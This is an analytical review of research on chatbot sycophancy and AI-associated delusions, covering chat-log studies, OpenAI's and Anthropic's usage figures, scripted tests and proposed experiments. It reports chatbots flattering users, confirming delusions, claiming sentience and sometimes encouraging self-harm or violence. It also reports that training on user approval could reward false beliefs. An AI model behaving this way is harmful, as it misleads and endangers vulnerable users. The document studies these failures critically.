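Some of the 19 people answered a survey about harm from chatbots that the team advertised from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who feel that AI has harmed them. Journalists referred a few whose stories they had investigated. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. The remaining logs contained 391,562 messages, almost a third of them from one person. Among messages where the logs recorded the model, 81% involved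 GPT-4o.

Several of these conversations began with ordinary requests. One person asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies. A third believed that AI was sentient and that OpenAI was committing genocide, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

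After reading samples of the logs, the researchers drew up 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might do. They then used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. To check the scores, human raters judged 20 messages for each code. The table shows the results for four of the chatbot codes, averaged across participants.

| What the chatbot did | Share of its messages | Flagged messages that most raters confirmed |
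|---|---|---|
| Praised, encouraged or reassured the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Gave the user or their ideas grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Restated what the user had said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Claimed or implied that it was sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |

The language model applied the codes too freely. Of the 280 randomly chosen messages in the check, it marked 49 as matching a code, while most raters found a match in only 25. The figure for grand significance is especially doubtful, although some examples are clear. One chatbot told a user that their insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

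Moore and colleagues combined the first three codes with three rarer ones into an overall measure of sycophancy. They put the share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic by this measure at more than 70% in one part of their article and more than 80% in another. Both figures include plain summaries and deserved encouragement as well as flattery.

The study also included no logs from people who used the same chatbots without becoming deluded. If GPT-4o praised or reassured everyone in 65% of its messages, that alone could not explain why these 19 people became deluded and most users did not. It could still have contributed, for instance by encouraging people who were already short of sleep or inclined to believe they had a special mission.

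After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at the same stage. The chatbot may have kept people talking by declaring its love, but people who have fallen in love with a chatbot would probably write to it for longer anyway.

The chatbots responded inconsistently to users in crisis. The researchers confirmed 69 messages about suicide or self-harm. In the three messages after each, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. After 82 messages about violence towards others, it discouraged violence in only 16.7% of cases. The article reports two different rates for encouraging violence, 33.3% and 17%. Only three participants sent five or more of the messages about suicide, and only two sent five or more about violence,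 so these percentages mostly reflect responses to a few people.

It is unclear how many of the 19 were psychologically vulnerable beforehand, because the researchers had no medical records to check. According to the automated coding, 15 of them mentioned in at least five messages that they had, or believed they had, a mental disorder. But raters confirmed only six of the ten messages they checked for this code, and a log of 20,000 messages can easily contain five false positives. The code also covers conditions such as ADHD, and some people may have mentioned a disorder only after the delusions began.

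The logs also cannot show how often chatbot users become deluded, because the researchers selected only people who had delusions. For each person in the sample, there may be ten or ten thousand others who had similar conversations and came to no harm.

### Who influenced whom

*The Dynamics of Delusion* fitted a statistical model to the logs of 19 people from the same project. Users endorsed a delusion in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots in 28.6% of theirs. A user can raise an idea once and then ask for five replies about it, so the chatbots' higher rate does not mean that they started the delusions.

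In the model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades as the conversation continues. A speaker's delusional message can influence the other speaker or the same one, so there are four kinds of influence. Each has a strength, β, and a rate of fading, λ. One delusional message multiplies the odds that the nth later message from the influenced speaker is delusional by:

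exp(β × e^(−λn))

The table applies this formula to the published estimates for an average participant.

| Influence | β | λ | Next message | Second message | Third message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 1.51 | 3.51 | 1.32 | 1.06 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.86 | 1.70 | 1.25 | 1.10 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 0.27 | 2.60 | 2.07 | 1.74 |
| User on themselves | 1.01 | 0.29 | 2.13 | 1.76 | 1.53 |

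Suppose there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that the chatbot's next message will be delusional. If the user writes that they can see the future, the odds rise to about 3.5 to 9, a chance of 28%. Two replies later, the user's message has almost no direct effect. But if the chatbot agreed with it, that agreement keeps the odds raised for longer.

These effects add up when delusional messages come in quick succession. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages accumulated the most because it faded slowly. A chatbot could therefore sustain a delusion without flattering anyone, by staying consistent with something it had already said.

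The researchers tested whether the chatbots merely echoed their users by refitting the model without any influence from chatbot to user. The fit became much worse (χ² = 2,988 with 3 degrees of freedom, p < 0.001), so what the chatbot had written helped predict what the user wrote next, even after allowing for the user's own earlier messages. This is stronger evidence of a feedback loop than the simulated conversations about paranoia, because these users were real people who had become deluded.

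This evidence is still weaker than an experiment that randomized when the chatbot endorsed a delusion. The model uses only a yes-or-no label for each message. A user who is becoming convinced of an idea might hint at it in messages that don't count as delusional, the chatbot might state it explicitly, and the user might then do the same. The chatbot's message would predict the user's, although the user might have said the same thing a minute later without it.

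The labelling itself could also create a link. The language model that labelled each message was given the three before it, so it could label "Yes, exactly" as delusional because of what the chatbot had just written. The user may already have believed the idea. The researchers acknowledge that they measured what people wrote, not what they believed, and that running the experiment would be unethical.

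One hypothesis is that chatbots can turn fairly harmless ideas into clinical delusions. Many people in the general population hold some delusional ideas. These become clinically significant when they cause more distress, take up more of a person's thoughts and are held with more conviction. A chatbot that keeps returning to an idea could plausibly cause these changes in someone without a diagnosis. The chat logs can't test this because they don't measure conviction or distress and include no one who held such an idea and stayed well.

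### Signs of psychosis among ChatGPT users

Companies can look at all their users, including the many who never join a support group. The 0.07% estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) and refers to people who use ChatGPT in a given week. Such signs appeared in 0.01% of messages. OpenAI also found explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in 0.15% of weekly users and signs of unusually strong attachment to ChatGPT in 0.15%, with some overlap between the two groups.

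OpenAI called this an initial analysis and warned that the estimates could change materially. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) points out that the figures come from the company's own software and that no one has independently verified them.

Even very accurate software can give a misleading figure for something rare. Suppose that 200 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania. The software correctly flags 180 of them but also wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the other users, or about 500 people. It would report about 680 people per million, or 0.07%, although the true share is 0.02%. Software that misses many cases could instead report too low a share.

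Even if OpenAI's figure of 0.07% is exactly right, it could arise without ChatGPT making anyone ill. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people. Schizophrenia affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, so if people with schizophrenia use ChatGPT as often as anyone else, about 2.7 million of those users have it. If one in five of them revealed a symptom in their messages in a given week, they alone would account for the 0.07%. Users with bipolar disorder or drug-induced psychosis would add to that number.

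The figure is equally compatible with real harm. People with schizophrenia may use ChatGPT less than others or avoid mentioning their symptoms to it. If so, the delusions of many of the 560,000 could have begun or grown worse in conversation with it. A count of people with symptoms does not show which possibility is true, when the symptoms started, or how the same people would have fared without a chatbot.

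*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, the American records study, reports a 0.013% prevalence of AI psychosis among patients diagnosed with psychosis and cites OpenAI's figures as converging evidence. The percentages are similar, but they do not support each other, because the study counted patients whose notes link a chatbot to worse symptoms, while OpenAI counted users with possible symptoms whatever the cause.

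OpenAI has the data for a better test. It estimates that an update to GPT-5 in October 2025 reduced unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. If bad replies cause or prolong many users' symptoms, fewer users should have shown signs of psychosis in the following weeks, particularly among people who had shown them before. The company did not report whether this happened. Releasing an update to randomly chosen users first would allow a fair comparison with those still using the old version.

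### A week of conversations with Claude

OpenAI's figure describes the state of users, whatever ChatGPT said to them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked at both sides of the conversation. The team, two researchers from Anthropic and two from outside the company, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models rated the conversations, so that no researcher had to read them. They looked for three ways in which a conversation could undermine a user's judgment:

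| Type | What a severe case involves | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a delusion or makes up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | The user leaves many decisions and actions to Claude | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were far more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. A mild case of reality distortion might be a chatbot failing to correct a wrong statistic.

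These figures count conversations that could mislead someone. The researchers also looked for signs that users had been misled, and found that in 0.048% of all conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. That is about a tenth of the number with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. Some users ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or prepared public announcements. Others may have done so without telling Claude, so the researchers think their estimate is probably a minimum.

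Claude most often reinforced falsehoods through sycophantic validation, and rarely invented them. For example, users described being followed, and Claude answered with words such as "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN". Users usually asked for this confirmation and then built on it, and few tested their ideas against other evidence.

The beliefs involved were often ordinary, and most commonly concerned what another person thought or felt, such as whether a partner was a narcissist. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Someone with no symptoms of psychosis may still lose a relationship after wrongly concluding that their partner is manipulative.

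The study also rated how vulnerable each user seemed. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, meaning an acute crisis or badly impaired judgment. This rating differs from a diagnosis or a questionnaire score, since a recently bereaved person who has just lost their home could count as vulnerable, while someone with well-controlled schizophrenia who asks for a recipe would not.

Sharma and colleagues found that the more vulnerable a user seemed, the more often the conversation had the potential to distort their judgment, and the more often it appeared to have done so. This fits the view that vulnerable people are at greater risk. But the same model rated both vulnerability and risk from the same conversation, so a single message could raise both ratings. A user who writes that the neighbours are plotting against them will seem more vulnerable than one who asks about tax returns,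 and also gives Claude a delusion to confirm.

The association may therefore arise because vulnerable people more often bring up subjects on which agreement is dangerous, rather than because the same agreement affects them more. Both explanations would be concerning, but they call for different safeguards. If the first is correct, a company could make its chatbot more careful with those subjects, whoever raises them.

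The rate for severe reality distortion, 0.076%, is a share of conversations, whereas OpenAI's 0.07% is a share of people, so their similarity is another coincidence. Someone who asks Claude every evening whether a secret agency is watching them could contribute seven conversations to the week's total. The rates are also approximate. Claude's rating was within one level of the human rating in more than 95% of the conversations that people checked, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could still rate a case severe when a person would rate it moderate.

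In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations, users had given each one a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Approval was higher than average for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort the user's judgment, but lower than average when users had acted on Claude's advice and seemed to regret it. Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more approval than average, presumably because they thought Claude had told them the truth. A company that trains its model on such ratings could therefore reward it for encouraging false beliefs.

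In the same sample, risky conversations became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic says it cannot tell why. Claude may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems or to rate such conversations.

### Tests with scripted messages

Chatbots are hard to compare using real conversations, because people with different problems may prefer different products. Researchers can avoid this by writing the user's messages themselves and giving the same ones to several models. Clinicians or another language model then grade the replies. In an example from OpenAI, the user says that aircraft are targeting them and stealing their thoughts. The desired reply takes the fear seriously but says that no outside force can steal or insert thoughts, then suggests ways to calm down and people to contact.

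Shen and colleagues used 79 psychotic prompts to compare versions of ChatGPT. Augustin and colleagues note that clinicians have rated some chatbot replies to psychotic prompts as inappropriate or only partly appropriate. Diel and colleagues' scoping review reports the same problem with replies to mental health questions more generally.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that its newer models handle mental health conversations better. Clinicians compared replies to 677 challenging mental health conversations and found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test with more than 1,000 conversations, the October version met OpenAI's standards 92% of the time and the version released in August did so 27% of the time. OpenAI had chosen conversations likely to provoke bad replies, so the 27% result does not mean that the August version failed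 nearly three-quarters of users in distress.

The clinicians' result is more convincing than the automated one. OpenAI used the same written standards to train the model and to grade it, so some of the rise from 27% to 92% may come from training the model for the test. But the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and most of the undesirable replies remained after the 39% reduction.

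*Between Help and Harm* evaluated five models' replies to people in various mental health crises. It found that GPT-5-nano did clearly better than GPT-4o-mini, another small OpenAI model, but it also found persistent risks across the five models.

Many of the most alarming results describe models that ChatGPT no longer offers. OpenAI removed GPT-4o in February 2026 and had already replaced the August version of GPT-5 with the October one. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* reports that, in simulations, GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations and the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. But Moore and colleagues also found sycophancy and delusional content in their participants' conversations with GPT-5, though they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

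A test with a single message misses what happens when a conversation goes on for days. Longer tests need a simulated user, and the designers have to decide how that user reacts to each reply, which is what we want to find out. *The Dynamics of Delusion* proposes replaying real delusional conversations instead. It also recommends testing whether a chatbot can recover after it has endorsed a delusion.

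All these tests measure the chatbot's replies, not their effect on users. A user may ignore a terrible reply, and a reply that clinicians approve of may not help, because contradicting a delusion often fails to change it. A higher score indicates a lower risk of harm only if people respond to the better replies as clinicians expect.

Scripted users also tend to be visibly unwell from the first message. The person who ended up planning a wedding with a chatbot's character had begun with a question about their career. Any model would have passed a safety test consisting of that question. To learn about ordinary users, researchers would have to start with similar requests and test whether the chatbot detects when the conversation stops being about work.

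## Direct comparisons: is the effect larger in vulnerable people?

No published experiment appears to have varied sycophancy and tested whether its effect depends on psychiatric diagnosis, psychosis risk, depression, loneliness or insecure attachment (lasting difficulty feeling secure in close relationships). The most similar experiments either varied sycophancy but tested other traits, or measured something closer to mental health without varying sycophancy.

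| Experiment | Varied sycophancy? | Traits tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Yes | Age, gender, ethnicity, personality, attitudes to AI, knowledge and use of AI | Larger effect among people who liked AI, in imagined quarrels |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Yes | Social ties, agreeableness, trust in AI, closeness to a confidant | No significant differences |
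| *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* | Yes | How often people use AI | AI advice narrowed the gap in choices more among weekly users |
| Fang and colleagues | No | Emotional attachment, trust in the chatbot, initial loneliness | Associations only |

### The inference behind "almost anyone"

In the preprint of their study of personal conflicts, Cheng and colleagues wrote that "anyone" can be susceptible to sycophantic AI, not just vulnerable people or those who know little about technology. They changed this to "almost anyone" in the published article. Their evidence for such broad susceptibility was that the effects barely changed when they controlled statistically for participants' traits, and that hardly any trait made the effects larger or smaller.

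The first reason is not evidence about who is susceptible. In the live chat, the two groups differed by 1.03 points in how right they felt without controls, and by 1.08 with all of them. Random assignment had already given the groups a similar mix of traits, so adjusting for those traits could hardly change the average difference. That average would have been just as stable if the chatbot had moved half of the participants by two points and the other half not at all.

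The second reason is relevant, but the traits the researchers measured did not include mental health. According to the preprint, they asked participants about their age, gender, ethnicity, personality, attitudes to AI, and the AI models they knew and used. They did not ask about diagnoses, symptoms or loneliness.

The closest trait they measured was neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxious, low or easily upset. It often accompanies depression and anxiety disorders but is not an illness. The preprint lists every moderator that was statistically significant before correction for multiple tests, and neuroticism is not among them. This is some evidence that anxious people were not much more affected than others. But the study measured all five personality traits with a ten-question form, and a measure that brief can easily miss a real difference. We can also learn very little about psychosis from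 this result.

A larger effect among depressed people would not necessarily mean greater harm. In the imagined quarrels, more neurotic participants felt less in the right and were more willing to make amends, after controlling for which reply they had read. Someone with depression may blame themselves for a quarrel that was not their fault. If a sycophantic chatbot persuades them that they did nothing wrong, it has made their judgment more accurate, and the critical chatbot would have been the harmful one.

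Cheng and colleagues could have made a better argument from the size of their effect. Suppose the choice of chatbot affected only 15% of the participants in the live chat, the top of the clinicians' estimate of how many people are prone to delusional thinking. To produce the average difference of 1.03 points, each of them would have had to move by 6.9 points on a 1-to-7 scale, which allows a move of at most six. To produce the half-point drop in willingness to repair the relationship, each would have had to move by 3.3 points, which is possible but hard to believe. The effect must therefore have reached many people outside any small vulnerable group. This supports the claim that ordinary users can be affected, at least when the alternative is a critical chatbot, but it leaves open whether vulnerable users are affected more.

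### Attitudes to AI and perceived objectivity

The statistical corrections in Cheng and colleagues' preprint imply that they tested for moderators with about 260 comparisons, 21 or 22 for each of six ratings in each of two experiments. At a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 13 apparent moderators. They found 12, so most of these are probably noise.

Attitudes to AI may be an exception. In the imagined quarrels, people who read the sycophantic reply felt more in the right than people who read the critical one, and this gap widened by 0.31 points for each extra point on the attitude scale. That result remained significant after the correction, but the same effect was not significant in the live chat (p = 0.08 before correction). The drop in willingness to repair the relationship also grew with each point of attitude, by 0.21 points in one experiment and 0.20 in the other. Neither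 estimate was significant after correction, but the same pattern in two separate groups is harder to attribute to chance.

The published article also reports that, in the experiment where Cheng and colleagues varied the supposed source of the reply, sycophancy had a larger effect on people who considered the adviser objective, both on feeling right (an interaction coefficient of 0.72) and on willingness to repair (−0.52).

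Participants judged the adviser's objectivity after reading its reply, so perceived objectivity is not a trait they already had. Participants who accepted the reply would probably call the adviser objective, whether it said they had handled Christmas well or had been inconsiderate. Those told they had handled it well would feel more in the right and the others less, so the gap would be wide among people who saw the adviser as objective, even if that impression had no influence on anyone.

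The finding about attitudes to AI has a similar problem. People who think highly of AI are likely to take both its praise and its criticism seriously, and both reactions would widen the gap between the sycophantic and critical conditions. The finding may therefore mean only that a chatbot can influence these people more easily in either direction.

These results could still matter for people at elevated risk of psychosis, who more often see AI as a therapist or friend and may therefore trust it more. But no one has tested this link in a single sample.

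### What 800 participants could show

Suppose that Cheng and colleagues had measured mental health in the live chat and that 5% of the 800 participants were vulnerable. That would be 40 people, with 20 assigned to each chatbot. The standard error, which measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, would be as follows for the difference between the effect on vulnerable people and the effect on everyone else:

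√(1/20 + 1/20 + 1/380 + 1/380) ≈ 0.32 standard deviations

The first two terms are for the vulnerable people in each condition, and the last two are for the others. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 40 vulnerable people. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true difference has to be about 2.8 times the standard error, or 0.9 standard deviations.

The average effect on feeling right was about 0.6 standard deviations. The experiment could reliably detect a larger effect on vulnerable people only if that effect were about 1.5 standard deviations, or two and a half times the average. It would miss an effect twice the average, which would be a serious difference, about half the time. The average effect on willingness to repair the relationship was smaller, and the experiment would miss a doubling of that effect nearly nine times in ten. Correcting for 20 other moderators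 would make detection even harder.

A finding of "no significant moderation" would therefore be very weak evidence that the effect is the same in both groups. Even if the estimated difference were zero, its 95% confidence interval would run from −0.64 to 0.64 standard deviations, so the true effect on vulnerable people could be anything from roughly zero to twice the effect on everyone else.

The next table shows how the calculation changes with the share of vulnerable participants. A difference of 0.3 standard deviations would mean that sycophancy affects vulnerable people about 50% more than it affects other people.

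| Share of participants who are vulnerable | Smallest difference that 800 people would reliably reveal | Participants needed to reveal a difference of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.91 | 7,300 |
| 15% | 0.55 | 2,700 |
| 28.5% (as in the survey of young adults) | 0.44 | 1,700 |
| 50% (equal numbers recruited) | 0.40 | 1,400 |

Recruiting equal numbers of vulnerable and other people would thus cut the experiment to about a fifth of the size. If 5% of people are vulnerable, researchers would need to screen 14,000 to find 700, but a short questionnaire is much cheaper than a 20-minute experiment. Cheng and colleagues paid $4 to each person who completed the live chat, so paying 1,400 participants would cost $5,600, plus the cost of screening. Cost is therefore not the main reason that researchers haven't tested mild harms directly.

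The preprint shows how unreliable estimates from very small groups can be. Ten of the 804 people in the first experiment were non-binary, and sycophancy seemed to reduce their willingness to make amends by 2.6 points more on a seven-point scale than in the comparison group. This difference narrowly missed significance after correction. The live chat also included ten non-binary people, and there the difference was not significant even before correction. An estimate based on a handful of psychiatric patients would be just as unreliable.

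### Social ties, experience with AI and attachment

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. They planned in advance to check whether the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social ties, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. None of these traits significantly changed the effect on any main outcome. In the team's study of a single conversation, how close people were to their usual confidant made no significant difference either. Ibrahim and colleagues cite these results to support their claim that sycophancy affects "even the median user".

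If isolated people were far more affected than others, the trial should have shown some sign of it, but it could easily have missed a moderate difference. About 680 people used either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, and the sycophantic one shifted their preference for AI advice by 0.19 standard deviations on average. If the effect were 50% larger for someone whose social ties were one standard deviation weaker than average, the trial would miss the difference about three times in four, by the same calculation as before.

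The trial's clearest sign of harm, lower satisfaction with social life, was not one of the main outcomes, so these tests do not cover it. Social ties are also an imperfect measure of loneliness, because people with many friends can feel lonely.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no difference by trust in AI, which seems to conflict with Cheng and colleagues' finding about attitudes, possibly because Ibrahim and colleagues compared the sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. If people who trust AI are more affected by both its praise and its criticism, trust should make less difference when neither chatbot criticises anyone.

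People who use AI less often might also be more vulnerable. In the experiment on economic decisions, talking to a chatbot brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, and this effect was larger among people who used AI at least weekly than among less frequent users (p = 0.02). Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that infrequent users are more naive about sycophancy.

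Regular users may trust chatbots more, though, or be better at getting useful facts out of them. Weekly users also range from people who look up one recipe a week to people who talk to a chatbot all night, so the result is not evidence that heavy users are safe.

In the March 2025 version of their four-week study, Fang and colleagues examined traits closer to mental health. People with a stronger tendency to become emotionally attached ended up lonelier, and those who trusted the chatbot more ended up more dependent on it. Both results come from exploratory analyses. The study also didn't compare the chatbots with a less agreeable one or with no chatbot, so people who form strong attachments might have been lonely that month anyway. Loneliness at the start strongly predicted loneliness at the end (β = 0.88), but one would expect that over four weeks with or without a chatbot.

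*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who talked to the companion chatbot Replika every day with a control group who played word games every day. It examined whether people who were lonely or struggling with their mental health were more susceptible to the chatbot's social effects. According to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial lasted 21 days, had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships. People who wanted more social connection tended to see the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their interactions with other people.

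This suggests that wanting company may make people more open to a chatbot's influence, whether helpful or harmful. But Replika differs from a word game in almost every way. Even a clear difference between lonely people and others would not show that flattery caused it.

### Chatbots designed to help

Other trials have tested chatbots built to improve mental health, but they may not show that distressed people can safely use AI. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 students at three American institutions to use an app called Flourish or join a waiting list for it. The app's chatbot asks users how they feel, talks with them and suggests exercises such as writing in a journal or complimenting someone.

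After six weeks, students with the app reported more positive feelings than those on the waiting list (d = 0.33). Loneliness fell in both groups, but faster among those with the app. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress. The researchers also tested whether the benefits depended on students' mental health at the start, and found no significant difference after correcting for multiple comparisons.

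This is one of the few chatbot trials to test whether the effect depended on participants' initial mental health, and it is mildly reassuring about such apps. However, the students were not patients, and the trial was small enough that it could have missed a sizeable difference in effect between more and less distressed students. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third owns shares in it. Students on the waiting list also knew they were not getting the app, which may have influenced their answers.

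Cachia and colleagues compared the whole app with no app, so we cannot tell from the benefits how sycophancy affected users. Flourish encourages people to act and to contact others, which could help even if the chatbot were too agreeable. To isolate the effect of sycophancy, researchers would have to give two groups the same app and make the chatbot more agreeable for one group.

Some newer chatbots, such as Therabot, are meant for treatment rather than general well-being. In their scoping review, Diel and colleagues explain that good results from clinical chatbots may not carry over to everyday use. Studies of these tools typically involve clinical supervision, a chatbot made for mental health, or special safeguards, while most reports of severe harm concern people who used a general-purpose chatbot without a clinician. A depressed person might therefore do well with a supervised therapy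 chatbot but badly when using ChatGPT alone.

*GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports a pilot trial that randomly assigned Afghan women to an hour's chat with GPT-4, an hour's chat with a "supportive listener", or a waiting list. The women completed a questionnaire about anxiety and depression beforehand and again a week later. This design is more useful because comparing two kinds of conversation is closer to a test of sycophancy than comparing a chatbot with nothing. But each kind of chat had only about 20 participants, the same as the number of vulnerable people in each condition of the imaginary experiment above, so the trial could reliably detect only a very large difference between the two.

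### Testing patients without harming them

No ethics committee should let researchers recruit people with active delusions and assign half of them to a chatbot that agrees with everything. Someone in a manic episode may not be able to give informed consent. But most people who count as vulnerable, such as those with past depression or a high score on a screening questionnaire, are not in crisis. Many of them already use chatbots on their own.

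To study vulnerable people, researchers could repeat the live chat about personal conflicts and add a mental health questionnaire. Cheng and colleagues limited the risk by choosing minor quarrels and telling the chatbot to offer to skip any sensitive topic. Researchers repeating the study would need to replace the critical chatbot, since its criticism could hurt someone with depression more than flattery would. A neutral chatbot that asked how the other person might have felt would be safer.

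A longer trial could reduce sycophancy instead of adding it. Patients who already used a chatbot would either continue as before or switch to a less agreeable version, so the trial would not expose anyone to more flattery than usual. It would also test whether making chatbots less agreeable helps patients. There would still be some risk, because a patient might miss the comfort of the old version on a bad night. Clinicians would have to check on participants regularly and be ready to withdraw them.

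Patients could also judge conversations without taking part in them. In the first study by Rehani and colleagues, each participant read one of 16 conversations about stressful topics and rated the chatbot's behaviour. If people with and without a history of psychosis did the same, researchers could learn whether one group is slower to notice flattery or more inclined to trust it. This would not show how flattery affects people when it is about them.

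Simulated users, such as those Dohnány and colleagues used to study paranoia, can help find dangerous chatbot replies before a trial begins without putting patients at risk. However, they cannot show how a patient would react to those replies.

Researchers would also have to decide which kind of sycophancy to test. Augustin and colleagues point out that in discussions of AI-associated delusions, "sycophancy" can mean validating a belief, elaborating on it, being effusive, or mirroring the user's emotions. Vulnerable people might be no more sensitive than others to effusive praise but much more sensitive to a chatbot that adds details to a suspicion. Researchers could not separate these effects in an experiment that varied every kind of sycophancy at once.

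*Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives a reason to expect such differences. The study compared conversations with delusional users to conversations with users who were only distressed. The longer a model had been offering emotional validation without a break, the lower its replies scored for safety, to about the same degree in both kinds of conversation (r ≈ −0.33). Accepting the user's premises was the only form of sycophancy whose link with safety differed between the two kinds of conversation. That is plausible, because accepting that someone has failed an exam is usually harmless, but accepting that the neighbours can read their thoughts may not be. The study scored only the models' replies, so it does not show whether users were affected differently.

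Someone with paranoid thoughts might be alarmed to learn after such an experiment, as Cheng and colleagues' participants did, that researchers had secretly instructed a chatbot to agree with them. It would be safer to tell everyone at the start that their chatbot might be more or less agreeable than usual, without saying which. Warning labels did not change how people judged their own conflicts in the earlier experiment, so telling participants this would probably not spoil the results.
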